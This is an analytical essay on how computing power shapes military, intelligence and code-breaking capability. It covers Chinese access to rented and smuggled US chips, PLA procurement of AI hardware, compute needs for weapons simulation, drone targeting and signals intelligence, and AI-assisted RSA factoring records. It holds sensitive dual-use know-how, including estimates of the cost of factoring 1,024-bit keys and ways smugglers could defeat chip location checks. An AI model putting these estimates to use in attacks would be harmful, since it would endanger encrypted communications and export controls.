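Chinese companies can rent chips that never enter China. American cloud providers account for around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and they don't publish how much of that they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, or from about a third of the estimated stock in China to nearly five times that stock. The upper figure is the most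 that could be available, so the true amount is probably well below it. The amount may be changing quickly, because the US government acted against both rented and smuggled chips in November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. At one H100-equivalent each, they could add almost a third to China's estimated stock of computing power. They don't count as Chinese computing power while they are in storage, but they could within weeks if Beijing lets them in.

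Working chips also differ in how much useful work they do. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If Horinger's chips sustained 25% of their peak speed where H100s would sustain 40%, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would do as much work as about 51,000 H100s. The connections between chips also matter, since chips scattered across hundreds of buildings are poorly suited to training one large model.

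A total also doesn't show who uses the chips. Cottier and Bye think that Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer, and a satellite can't distinguish a military user from a video company. Procurement records show more about users. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes, most of them with government and defence ties, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. That number is too small to notice in a stock of about two million.

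### Tracking chips and customers

Companies could use location verification to do the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Slow cables and busy networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

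With such checks, Nvidia could have noticed 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips as soon as they stopped responding. It would not have learned where they were, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. Some honest customers also keep their computers offline for security, so a chip that stops responding has not necessarily been smuggled. A more skilled smuggler might extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from another machine near the server. That would be hard to do for thousands of chips if the hardware protects its keys well.

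Buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The timing check does not require a shutdown function, but a foreign buyer cannot easily rule out other hidden functions, and that suspicion gives Huawei a selling point. Location verification would also not help analysts count Huawei's own chips, which are a growing part of what they are trying to estimate.

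ChinaTalk favours a "know your customer" scheme, similar to the rules that make banks identify their clients. If the scheme covered cloud providers, it could narrow the estimate for rented chips, which has the widest range. Providers would have to pay for it and hand over confidential business information, and Chinese customers could hide their identities through shell companies or move to providers outside American reach. Even after identifying a customer, a provider may not know what the customer is computing. American inspectors who visited exported computers in the 1990s had the same difficulty.

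## Which military uses of AI need large amounts of computing power?

Military uses of AI differ enormously in how much computing power they need. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, while the software that steers a drone towards a truck can run on a single module that draws 15 watts. Because of this range, a cloud provider that knew what a military customer was computing could infer a good deal from the size of the job.

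| Use | What drives the demand | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating nuclear and hypersonic weapons | Fine grids, short time steps and 64-bit numbers | From a few dozen chips to a supercomputer |
| Training a frontier model | Number of parameters and tokens | Tens of thousands of AI chips for months |
| Adapting an existing model | Size of the model and of the new data | 8 to 16 AI chips for hours or days |
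| Running large models for planning and target selection | Number of users, documents and images | From one or two servers to a few hundred chips |
| Recognition and navigation on board drones and missiles | Battery, heat, weight and jamming | One small module |

### Simulating weapons

A country that has stopped test explosions of its nuclear weapons has to calculate how they would behave. Designers of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, also rely heavily on calculation because test flights are expensive. The software divides space into small cells, calculates how the pressure, temperature and speed in each cell change over a short time step, and repeats this for the next step.

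Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation multiplies their number by eight. The time steps must also be half as long, or a shock wave could cross a whole cell in one step. The total work therefore grows 16-fold, so a computer ten times as fast allows cells only about 1.8 times narrower.

These simulations also need precise numbers. A 16-bit number holds three or four significant digits, and a 64-bit number about sixteen. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. A simulation adds small changes to large numbers at every step, so with 16-bit numbers many of the changes would disappear. A language model tolerates rough arithmetic much better, since it mainly has to rank the right token above the others.

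A chip that is fast for AI can therefore be slow at running simulations. On its ordinary circuits, Nvidia's A100 performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about 3% of its top 16-bit speed. The H20 performs about 1 trillion.

The Chinese military's interest in using such chips for simulation is well documented. The units that have sought them include some that simulate nuclear explosions, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, describes a smaller case in which a university institute bought computing services with at least 24 A100s in April, for 375,000 yuan (about $53,000), to simulate structures and fluid flow.

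Those 24 chips perform about 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The US rule on Chinese supercomputers starts at more than 400 times that speed. But the chips are roughly 3,000 times as fast as the 76,000 MTOPS at the top of the 1990s range for three-dimensional nuclear shock physics. As in the 1990s, it is hard to name a minimum speed, because extra computing power mostly lets designers work in finer detail and try more designs.

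*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes two more requests. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. That is about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, or roughly ten well-equipped servers. A year later another request specified a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could help model weapons, but the H20 is so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that the buyer probably planned a kind of simulation that needs less precision.

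### Training and adapting models

Training a frontier model from scratch needs more AI computing power than any other single military job, but the PLA does not appear to do it. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models. PLA units then look for ways to use them.

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. It wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, presumably of how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. If the laboratory fine-tuned the larger model on a billion tokens of its own data, the training would take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would finish that in about 18 hours, but they would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

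Sixteen H100s also have about the right amount of memory. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, rented on a similar scale. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to refine models and train them by trial and error. If both servers ran throughout at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The contracts together cost about $124,000.

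Almost any armed force could afford to adapt a model this way if someone else has already trained it. For this use, a country's large clusters matter mainly because civilian companies use them to train models that the military can later adapt.

### Maven in the Iran war

Armies can use large models to read reports, compare them with sensor data and suggest what to attack. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes its use in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

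Producing the target list may have taken little computing power. Anthropic has not published Claude's size, but if the model has 100 billion active parameters and processes 100,000 tokens (a fairly long book) for each target, 1,000 targets take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 14 hours, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory. If each target required a hundred times as much text, 58 chips could do the work in a day.

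These figures leave out the analysis of satellite images and drone video, the spare capacity needed to answer many officers quickly at once, and the lower utilisation common when models generate answers. Even so, the total is tiny compared with a frontier training run. Most of the computation behind the target list took place before the war, when Anthropic trained the model. To predict this capability from computing power, an analyst would have needed to look at Anthropic's clusters as well as the Pentagon's.

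The number of targets is also weak evidence of military value, because it doesn't show how many were correct or how many human planners would have found without the model. A single reviewer working round the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each of the 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but adding chips to run the same model faster doesn't remove such errors.

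### On board drones and missiles

Maven's users need a connection to a data centre, which drones and missiles often lack. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from a Washington think tank, gives the example of Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links and Russian forces have jammed satellite navigation over large areas. Transmitting also gives away a unit's position, and Ukrainian forces have found and struck Russian command posts. Some drones in Ukraine therefore carry processors that let them coordinate their routes and strikes without a distant server.

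Even a working data link adds delay. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers more than 150 metres in a tenth of a second, so it can't wait long for a server to identify objects in its camera images.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI for ships, aircraft and forward bases needs different hardware and power supplies from commercial AI. A unit cannot use a model that its equipment cannot run, however well the model performs in a data centre.

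Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, collected specifications that show how wide the gap is. Their figures for one of Nvidia's small modules and for the version of the H100 on a plug-in card make this comparison, with eight of the cards standing for a server:

| | Jetson Orin Nano module | One H100 card | Eight H100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed on ordinary circuits (trillion FLOP/s) | 2.56 | 204.9 | 1,639 |
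| Power (watts) | 7–15 | 350 | 2,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 80 | 640 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | 68 | 2,039 | 16,312 |

The AI circuits on both chips are faster than this, and the rest of the server holding the eight cards would also need power. A complete server with the faster version of the H100 draws 10.2 kilowatts, as much as 680 of the modules. If it powered nothing else, including the propellers, a 77-watt-hour battery of the size a small camera drone might carry could run one H100 card for 13 minutes or the module for about five hours.

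Engineers respond by choosing smaller models, which make more mistakes. Miller and Lohn compared versions of YOLOv7, a family of models that find and label objects in images. The largest needs 843 billion operations per image and scores 56.8% on a standard test, where 100% would be perfect. The smallest needs 13.8 billion and scores 38.7%. At 40% of its ordinary speed, the Jetson module could process 74 images a second with the small model but only 1.2 with the large one. A truck at 72 kilometres an hour moves about 16 metres while the large model processes one image.

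Such models can score worse in real conditions. In one experiment that Miller and Lohn cite, performance fell by 40–45% on images closer to real use. Miller and Lohn judged that no open model of the time was reliable enough for automatic targeting. That judgement is now out of date because both the models and the modules have improved, but a drone's battery still limits how much computing it can do on board.

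Training an image model also takes little computing power. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as recognition, so training the largest YOLOv7 model on 118,000 images, each shown 300 times, would take 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than three days on one H100. That is about a millionth of the computing power used in a 10^26 FLOP training run. This estimate supports Miller and Lohn's conclusion that an adversary that can't get the best data-centre chips may still compete on the battlefield.

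Image recognition can need more computing power when a fixed site has many cameras. One PLA request for a base-security system specified more than 1,000 cameras. Running the largest YOLOv7 model on 30 images a second from each of 1,000 cameras would take about 63 H100s at 40% utilisation, while the smallest model would need only one. An analyst who knew the number of cameras but not the model could therefore misjudge the computing power needed by a factor of about 60.

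Some Chinese military researchers hope to put language models on drones too. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study by Cheung and Lau (2025), summarises their writings. One paper proposes running DeepSeek on drones because it is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. Experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small platforms and prefer V3, which they describe as more compact.

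R1 and V3 each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model would need 84 times the Jetson module's memory. A drone could carry a much smaller model, such as one with 7 billion parameters stored at half a byte each. The module could read that model's 3.5 gigabytes about 19 times a second, so it could generate at most 19 tokens a second. This might be fast enough to interpret an order, but not to dodge an interceptor. The papers are better evidence of the researchers' ambitions than of anything the PLA can deploy.

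### What the PLA asks for

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, and these are the best public evidence of what it wants AI for. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They read a large part of these themselves, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. They left most requests for robots, semiconductors and satellites for later studies.

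The requests covered nearly every kind of job, from sharpening sonar signals so that torpedoes home in better to predicting social unrest from news and social media. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, which small vision models can often do. Other requests were for large language models to gather material for psychological operations. Mapping the normal noise and temperature of the oceans, which helps in hunting submarines, involved so much data that some requests were for storage and computing power alone.

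Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, because many were vague or combined several tasks. Their study therefore can't show what share of PLA projects need large amounts of computing power. But most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. A contractor with so little money and time will adapt an existing model rather than train a frontier model.

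Bresnick (2026) similarly writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that combining sensor feeds, running language models and supporting decisions need advanced computing, while several uses of computer vision do not. Stricter export controls would therefore hamper some of China's military AI projects but not others.

In their April analysis, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026, including the one for the sixteen H100s. Some were for chips that the United States did not restrict.

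The largest count of chip requests comes from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the business-intelligence company WireScreen. It covers more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular model of AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

In the biggest contract in WireScreen's study, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. Even if each server held eight H100s, a generous assumption at that price, the cluster would need just over two years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The cluster would still be very useful for simulation and for adapting and running models.

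Two other investigations looked mainly at universities and research institutes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found the 56 restricted chips already mentioned, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Sellers often buried them in large orders for many products. Baptista reviewed 26 records from 2026 and found that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought two H200s for its management school in October, despite being on the US blacklist.

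Cheung and Lau searched for models instead of chips. Over about six months in 2025, they found dozens of PLA documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total. Private companies won most of the contracts.

| Study | Evidence | Main count |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | PLA requests, 2023–24 | More than 9,000 related to AI |
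| McFaul and Bresnick | PLA requests, 2023–26 | Hundreds for US-designed AI hardware |
| WireScreen | Military and government records, 2019–25 | More than 540 naming a chip model |
| C4ADS | University and institute contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips |
| Cheung and Lau | PLA documents, about six months of 2025 | Dozens naming DeepSeek |

The counts can't be added together because some are of documents and others are of chips, and one document can cover a single chip or hundreds. The same request may also appear in several studies.

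### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says these quantities are trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than any quantity in the records. In a statement to The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the company called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on a few dozen second-hand chips. Nvidia said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology.

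Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips is a fair benchmark for training frontier models but a poor one for most of what the PLA asks for. A laboratory can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model on sixteen chips, and a drone can recognise vehicles without any of the large chips. The records also leave out classified purchases, so they can't show how many chips the PLA has.

Nvidia has a better case on domestic supply, because many military jobs are small. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. If the PLA took 1% of them, it would have 7,500, many times the number that C4ADS found. Cheung and Lau also describe a company, 100 Trust, that has sold the defence sector tens of millions of yuan worth of AI hardware, based mainly on Huawei chips. "Millions to spare" is much harder to believe, since Chinese developers are short of chips, although a government can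 give its army priority.

Military buyers probably keep asking for Nvidia products partly because the chips perform better and partly because engineers have years of software written for Nvidia hardware. In November 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress reported that Chinese AI chips still trailed the best American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). WireScreen found that units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which suggests that they felt pressure to buy domestic equipment but still wanted the American chips.

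McFaul and Bresnick argue that export controls can affect China's military modernisation regardless of how many chips the PLA buys, because the PLA adopts commercial Chinese models and companies trained many of those models on US-designed chips. One request from August 2025 was for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another specified DeepSeek as part of a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

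A military that downloads a trained model benefits from the computation used to train it. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s would need 16 years to perform that many operations, but anyone can download the trained model. This access is the strongest reason to treat China's civilian chips as relevant to its army.

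It is less clear how much the PLA would lose if those companies had fewer chips. A unit that wants to translate documents may do nearly as well with last year's version of a public model. The PLA could also download open-weight models from other countries, though it might not trust them. Fewer chips are more likely to matter for demanding work such as planning an operation, where a better model could change the outcome. McFaul and Bresnick favour tighter chip controls and published their analysis two days before a congressional committee was due to discuss them, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips.

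### From a request to a working system

A request for bids proves that someone in the organisation wanted a product and had permission to look for it. An award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither proves that the chips arrived, that engineers got the system working or that any soldier used it. The New York Times and The Wire China both note that the records WireScreen used do not document final delivery. According to WireScreen's title, however, the PLA "has been acquiring" chips, and WireScreen's author, John Costello, told the Times that the data "directly and irrefutably" showed American technology equipping the Chinese military.

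Some smuggled chips have very likely reached the Chinese military. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, as Baptista points out, and smugglers have brought many chips into the country. The records support this conclusion better than they support any particular count.

Even a contract award notice can leave the exact product unclear. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a June contract for "one batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and small desktop AI computers. The notice does not specify whether the cards were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China. The price of about $22,000 would cover perhaps ten items at most.

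The purposes of these purchases are also uncertain. C4ADS lists a maritime university that sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, though it had not yet awarded the tender. A PLA cyber unit asked for four servers with A100s that could run a password-cracking program, which benefits from fast chips but does not require AI. Treating every AI chip purchase as evidence of military AI would therefore exaggerate its extent, but excluding civilian buyers would miss research that later reaches the armed forces.

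Failed requests may be the most informative records, because they show where a shortage of chips had an effect. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases after the US restrictions of 2022 and 2023 and had to advertise them again in another form, so a simple count of requests may include the same purchase twice. Military buyers lowered some of their technical requirements, turned to shell companies and rented more computing power from commercial data centres. Costello estimates that they took about a year to adapt.

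## How does computing power translate into intelligence and cyber capability?

American spy agencies, like Chinese military buyers, ran short of chips. In May 2026 they could not run some of the newest AI models on their classified networks, even though most of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States.

The way computing power limits intelligence and cyber work depends on the job. An agency that sifts intercepted messages needs enough chips to run a good model on everything it collects. Code-breakers need more computing power for each extra bit in a key, and a formula predicts roughly how much more. Hackers need a capable model, but once somebody has trained one, an attack on a network may cost less than $200 in computing.

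### Sifting intercepts

Intelligence agencies collect far more messages and documents than their analysts can read. Large language models can read the rest. They are particularly valuable for finding intercepts that people have overlooked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

Suppose an agency collects a billion messages a day, each 200 tokens long, and processes them all with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or about 1,160 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, it processes six times as many tokens and needs about 7,000 chips at the same utilisation. The number could be higher, because chips usually sustain less of their peak speed when a model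 is writing.

The agency could use fewer chips by having a model with 1 billion parameters read everything first and pass on the most promising 1%. Without the written reasoning, the two models together would need only about 23 chips. But the small model would discard some messages that the large one would have recognised as important, and those are the ones analysts are most likely to have overlooked already. Extra chips let an agency use its best model on a larger share of what it collects, but they don't help with messages it never intercepted or cannot decrypt.

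### The $9 billion request

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchips". The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had too few of these on their classified networks, so they could not use the new versions for secret work or test them properly.

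The officials did not explain why the newest models needed this chip, but memory is a likely reason. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four servers, and the slower connections between them would delay every token. Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell systems in racks that connect 72 processors with fast links.

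The NSA had an alternative in Anthropic's Mythos model, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation already available to the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* describes Mythos as supposedly the only short-term fix for the NSA's classified networks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the agency to keep using Anthropic's model although the Pentagon, in a dispute with the company, had labelled it a supply-chain threat. Two models of the same generation can differ greatly in which chips they need, so an analyst can't infer from an agency's older chips that it lacks access to advanced AI.

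The problem would take time to solve, even with more money. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, although the administration was redirecting $800 million from other programmes to buy some capacity sooner. The agencies mostly run their classified models in Amazon data centres that are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, so Amazon can't simply give them part of an ordinary data centre. The new chips also need liquid cooling and much more electricity, so the halls have to be built or refitted first.

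OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use ChatGPT even if the chips had been available. In the meantime, agencies could run some jobs on unclassified networks, but doing so risked exposing secrets.

The account depends on unnamed officials, and the White House called such leaks selective and unverified without denying the shortage. If the officials are right, the episode is a strong reason not to judge intelligence capability by a country's total computing power. The sum was modest by commercial standards, a little less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter later that year. The agencies lacked a specific type of chip installed in a specific type of building, and they had not budgeted enough for it in earlier years.

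### OpenAI's proposal for a reserve

Four days after the news of the request, OpenAI asked congressional leaders to go further. In a letter, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute", a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the US government stores for supply disruptions. He argued that new models appear every few months while new data centres take much longer, so the government has to secure capacity before it knows exactly what it will run.

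His best example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already there, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security work when the model became available.

Lehane acknowledges that the comparison with oil has limits. Oil can be stored for decades, but chips become outdated quickly because Nvidia typically releases a new one every year. In May, the agencies' chips were too old for some models, and a reserve would have the same problem unless Congress paid to renew it regularly. Computing power also can't be saved up, so any time a chip sits idle is lost. A practical reserve would probably have to run routine work most of the time and interrupt it in an emergency.

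OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in the proposal. More Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks would let the government buy OpenAI's newest models, at a time when Anthropic's model was the one the NSA could run. The letter also promotes OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes. Because it cites the New York Times report, it isn't independent evidence of a shortage. Slow construction is still a real problem, and it would affect any company's models.

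### How the cost of factoring grows

Code-breaking depends more predictably on computing power. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, is secure because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but finding those primes from their product is very difficult. Users publish the product and keep the primes secret, because anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and read the messages. The length of an RSA key is the number of binary digits, or bits, in the product.

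The fastest published method for long keys is the number field sieve, which looks for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For example, 91 is 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), so its factors are 7 and 13. Nobody can guess such a pair for a number with hundreds of digits, so the software collects billions of smaller relations between numbers, a stage called sieving, and then solves a huge system of equations to combine some of them into two such squares.

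For a number N, the work grows roughly as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

work ∝ exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

Near the current record, adding about 25 bits to an RSA key doubles the work of factoring it. With ordinary secret-key encryption, where an attacker has to try one key after another, a single extra bit doubles the work, which is why RSA keys are so much longer. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key.

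The formula leaves out slowly changing factors, so it is better for comparing keys of similar length than for predicting how much computation breaking a single key takes. Experts' estimates agree with it fairly well. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers who factored an 829-bit number in 2020, expected an 862-bit number to be about three times as hard to factor, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, and the formula gives 2.6. The team that earlier factored a 768-bit number judged a 1,024-bit key to be about 1,000 times harder, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, and the formula gives about 1,200.

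| Key length (bits) | Work relative to 896 bits, by the formula | Computing used or projected |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 0.15 | 2,700 core-years (2020) |
| 862 | 0.39 | 13.4 GPU-years (September 2026) |
| 896 | 1 | About 30 GPU-years (September 2026) |
| 1,024 | 30 | About 900 GPU-years (projected) |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | About 10^12 GPU-years (projected) |

A core-year is one core of an ordinary processor running for a year. A GPU is a graphics processor, and most of Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs.

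### The records of September 2026

The public record for factoring RSA numbers stood at 829 bits for more than six years. That computation used tens of thousands of machines over a few months, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, broke the record on 3 September 2026 by factoring the 862-bit number RSA-260. On 19 September, an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

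Lu's computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000 at market prices, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical account. Preparing the sieve took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813 and solving the equations took 467. The whole run lasted about two weeks.

Sieving, which took over three-quarters of the chip time, splits into pieces that different machines can work on separately, so idle chips scattered around a company are useful for it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle GPUs. The equations are harder to split. Lu's matrix had 98.4 billion non-zero entries, which at four bytes each would fill almost 400 gigabytes, or the memory of five H100s. So an actor's total chip count is a fairly good guide to how many long keys it can factor,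 though a poor guide to whether it can train a frontier model.

FLOP/s is a less suitable unit for factoring, because the sieve works mostly with whole numbers and depends heavily on memory. Two chips with the same AI rating could factor at considerably different speeds.

### Faster chips or better software?

AI agents working under Lu and Weis helped adapt open-source factoring software to run on GPUs. Lu later described how Cognition's Devin agents wrote and tuned code and organised the computation, although the first reports had suggested that he used no AI. Neither record involved a new algorithm.

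By the formula, Lu's number would have taken about 6,900 core-years with the methods and processors of 2020. He used 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of more than 500 of the older cores. The saving in money was smaller because a GPU costs far more than one core. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known earlier method.

Much of the tenfold saving may have come from hardware rather than AI. Computing performance per dollar usually rises six- to tenfold in six and a half years, so if Lu was comparing his costs with those of 2020, better hardware could account for most of the saving. If he was comparing both methods at 2026 prices, the saving came from moving the work to GPUs, which required new software as well as the chips.

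The long gap between records suggests that suitable software was lacking. Powerful data-centre GPUs had been on sale for years, but nobody had publicly used them to break the record. AI agents made the necessary programming much easier for one engineer, but it is unclear how much easier, because nobody ran the same project without them.

The second record gives a cleaner comparison because hardware hardly changes in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is 2.2 times Lu's total, compared with the 2.6 times the formula predicts. The difference is small enough that better code, faster chips or the formula's imprecision could explain it.

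AI has also improved methods of attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and factor the keys with less computation. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*, puts the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5. A reduction like this has the same effect as owning 3.5 times as many chips, but it would not show up in satellite images or customs records.

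### The step to 1,024 bits

By the formula, a 1,024-bit key takes 30 times as much work as Weis's 896-bit number, or about 900 GPU-years. Some 11,000 chips could do that in a month. It would cost around $28 million at the roughly $85 per GPU-day implied by Lu's estimate. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher, because the final system of equations also grows and is harder to spread over many chips, though DeepMind's improvements might reduce it. According to Ivezic, Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own fleets of data-centre GPUs.

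Intelligence agencies don't announce what they can factor, so the public record is only a lower limit on their abilities. A large agency could have afforded to factor a 1,024-bit key before 2026, and the new software makes it cheaper.

Security standards already treat 1,024-bit RSA keys as obsolete, but these keys were widely used around 2010. An agency that stored encrypted messages then could still learn something from them. In a common arrangement described by Eisele, the sender encrypts the message with a fresh secret key and encrypts that key with the recipient's RSA key. Anyone who saved the encrypted message and the encrypted key can read the message years later by factoring the RSA key.

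An agency would have to repeat most of the work for each RSA key. At $28 million per key, factoring a thousand keys would cost $28 billion, so the agency would have to choose its targets. With ten times the computing power, it could factor ten times as many 1,024-bit keys in a year, but the longest key it could factor would be only about 85 bits longer.

Even enormous differences in computing power between countries hardly affect their ability to factor 2,048-bit keys, the current standard. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the record, estimates that such a key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. If Weis's chips were about as fast as H100s, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need more than 50,000 years to factor one 2,048-bit key.

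That projection assumes nobody finds a better method, and such assumptions have been wrong before. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the time. A group of researchers and volunteers factored it in 1994.

A fundamentally faster algorithm would change how much computing power code-breaking takes. If the work grew only with the cube of the key's length, for example, a 2,048-bit key would be 12 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and anyone with the resources for the September records would have the resources to break it. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a method of this general kind. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-written papers from Google Research as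 a likely source of the rumour. Those papers proved the existing sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions of earlier analyses, but did not make the sieve faster.

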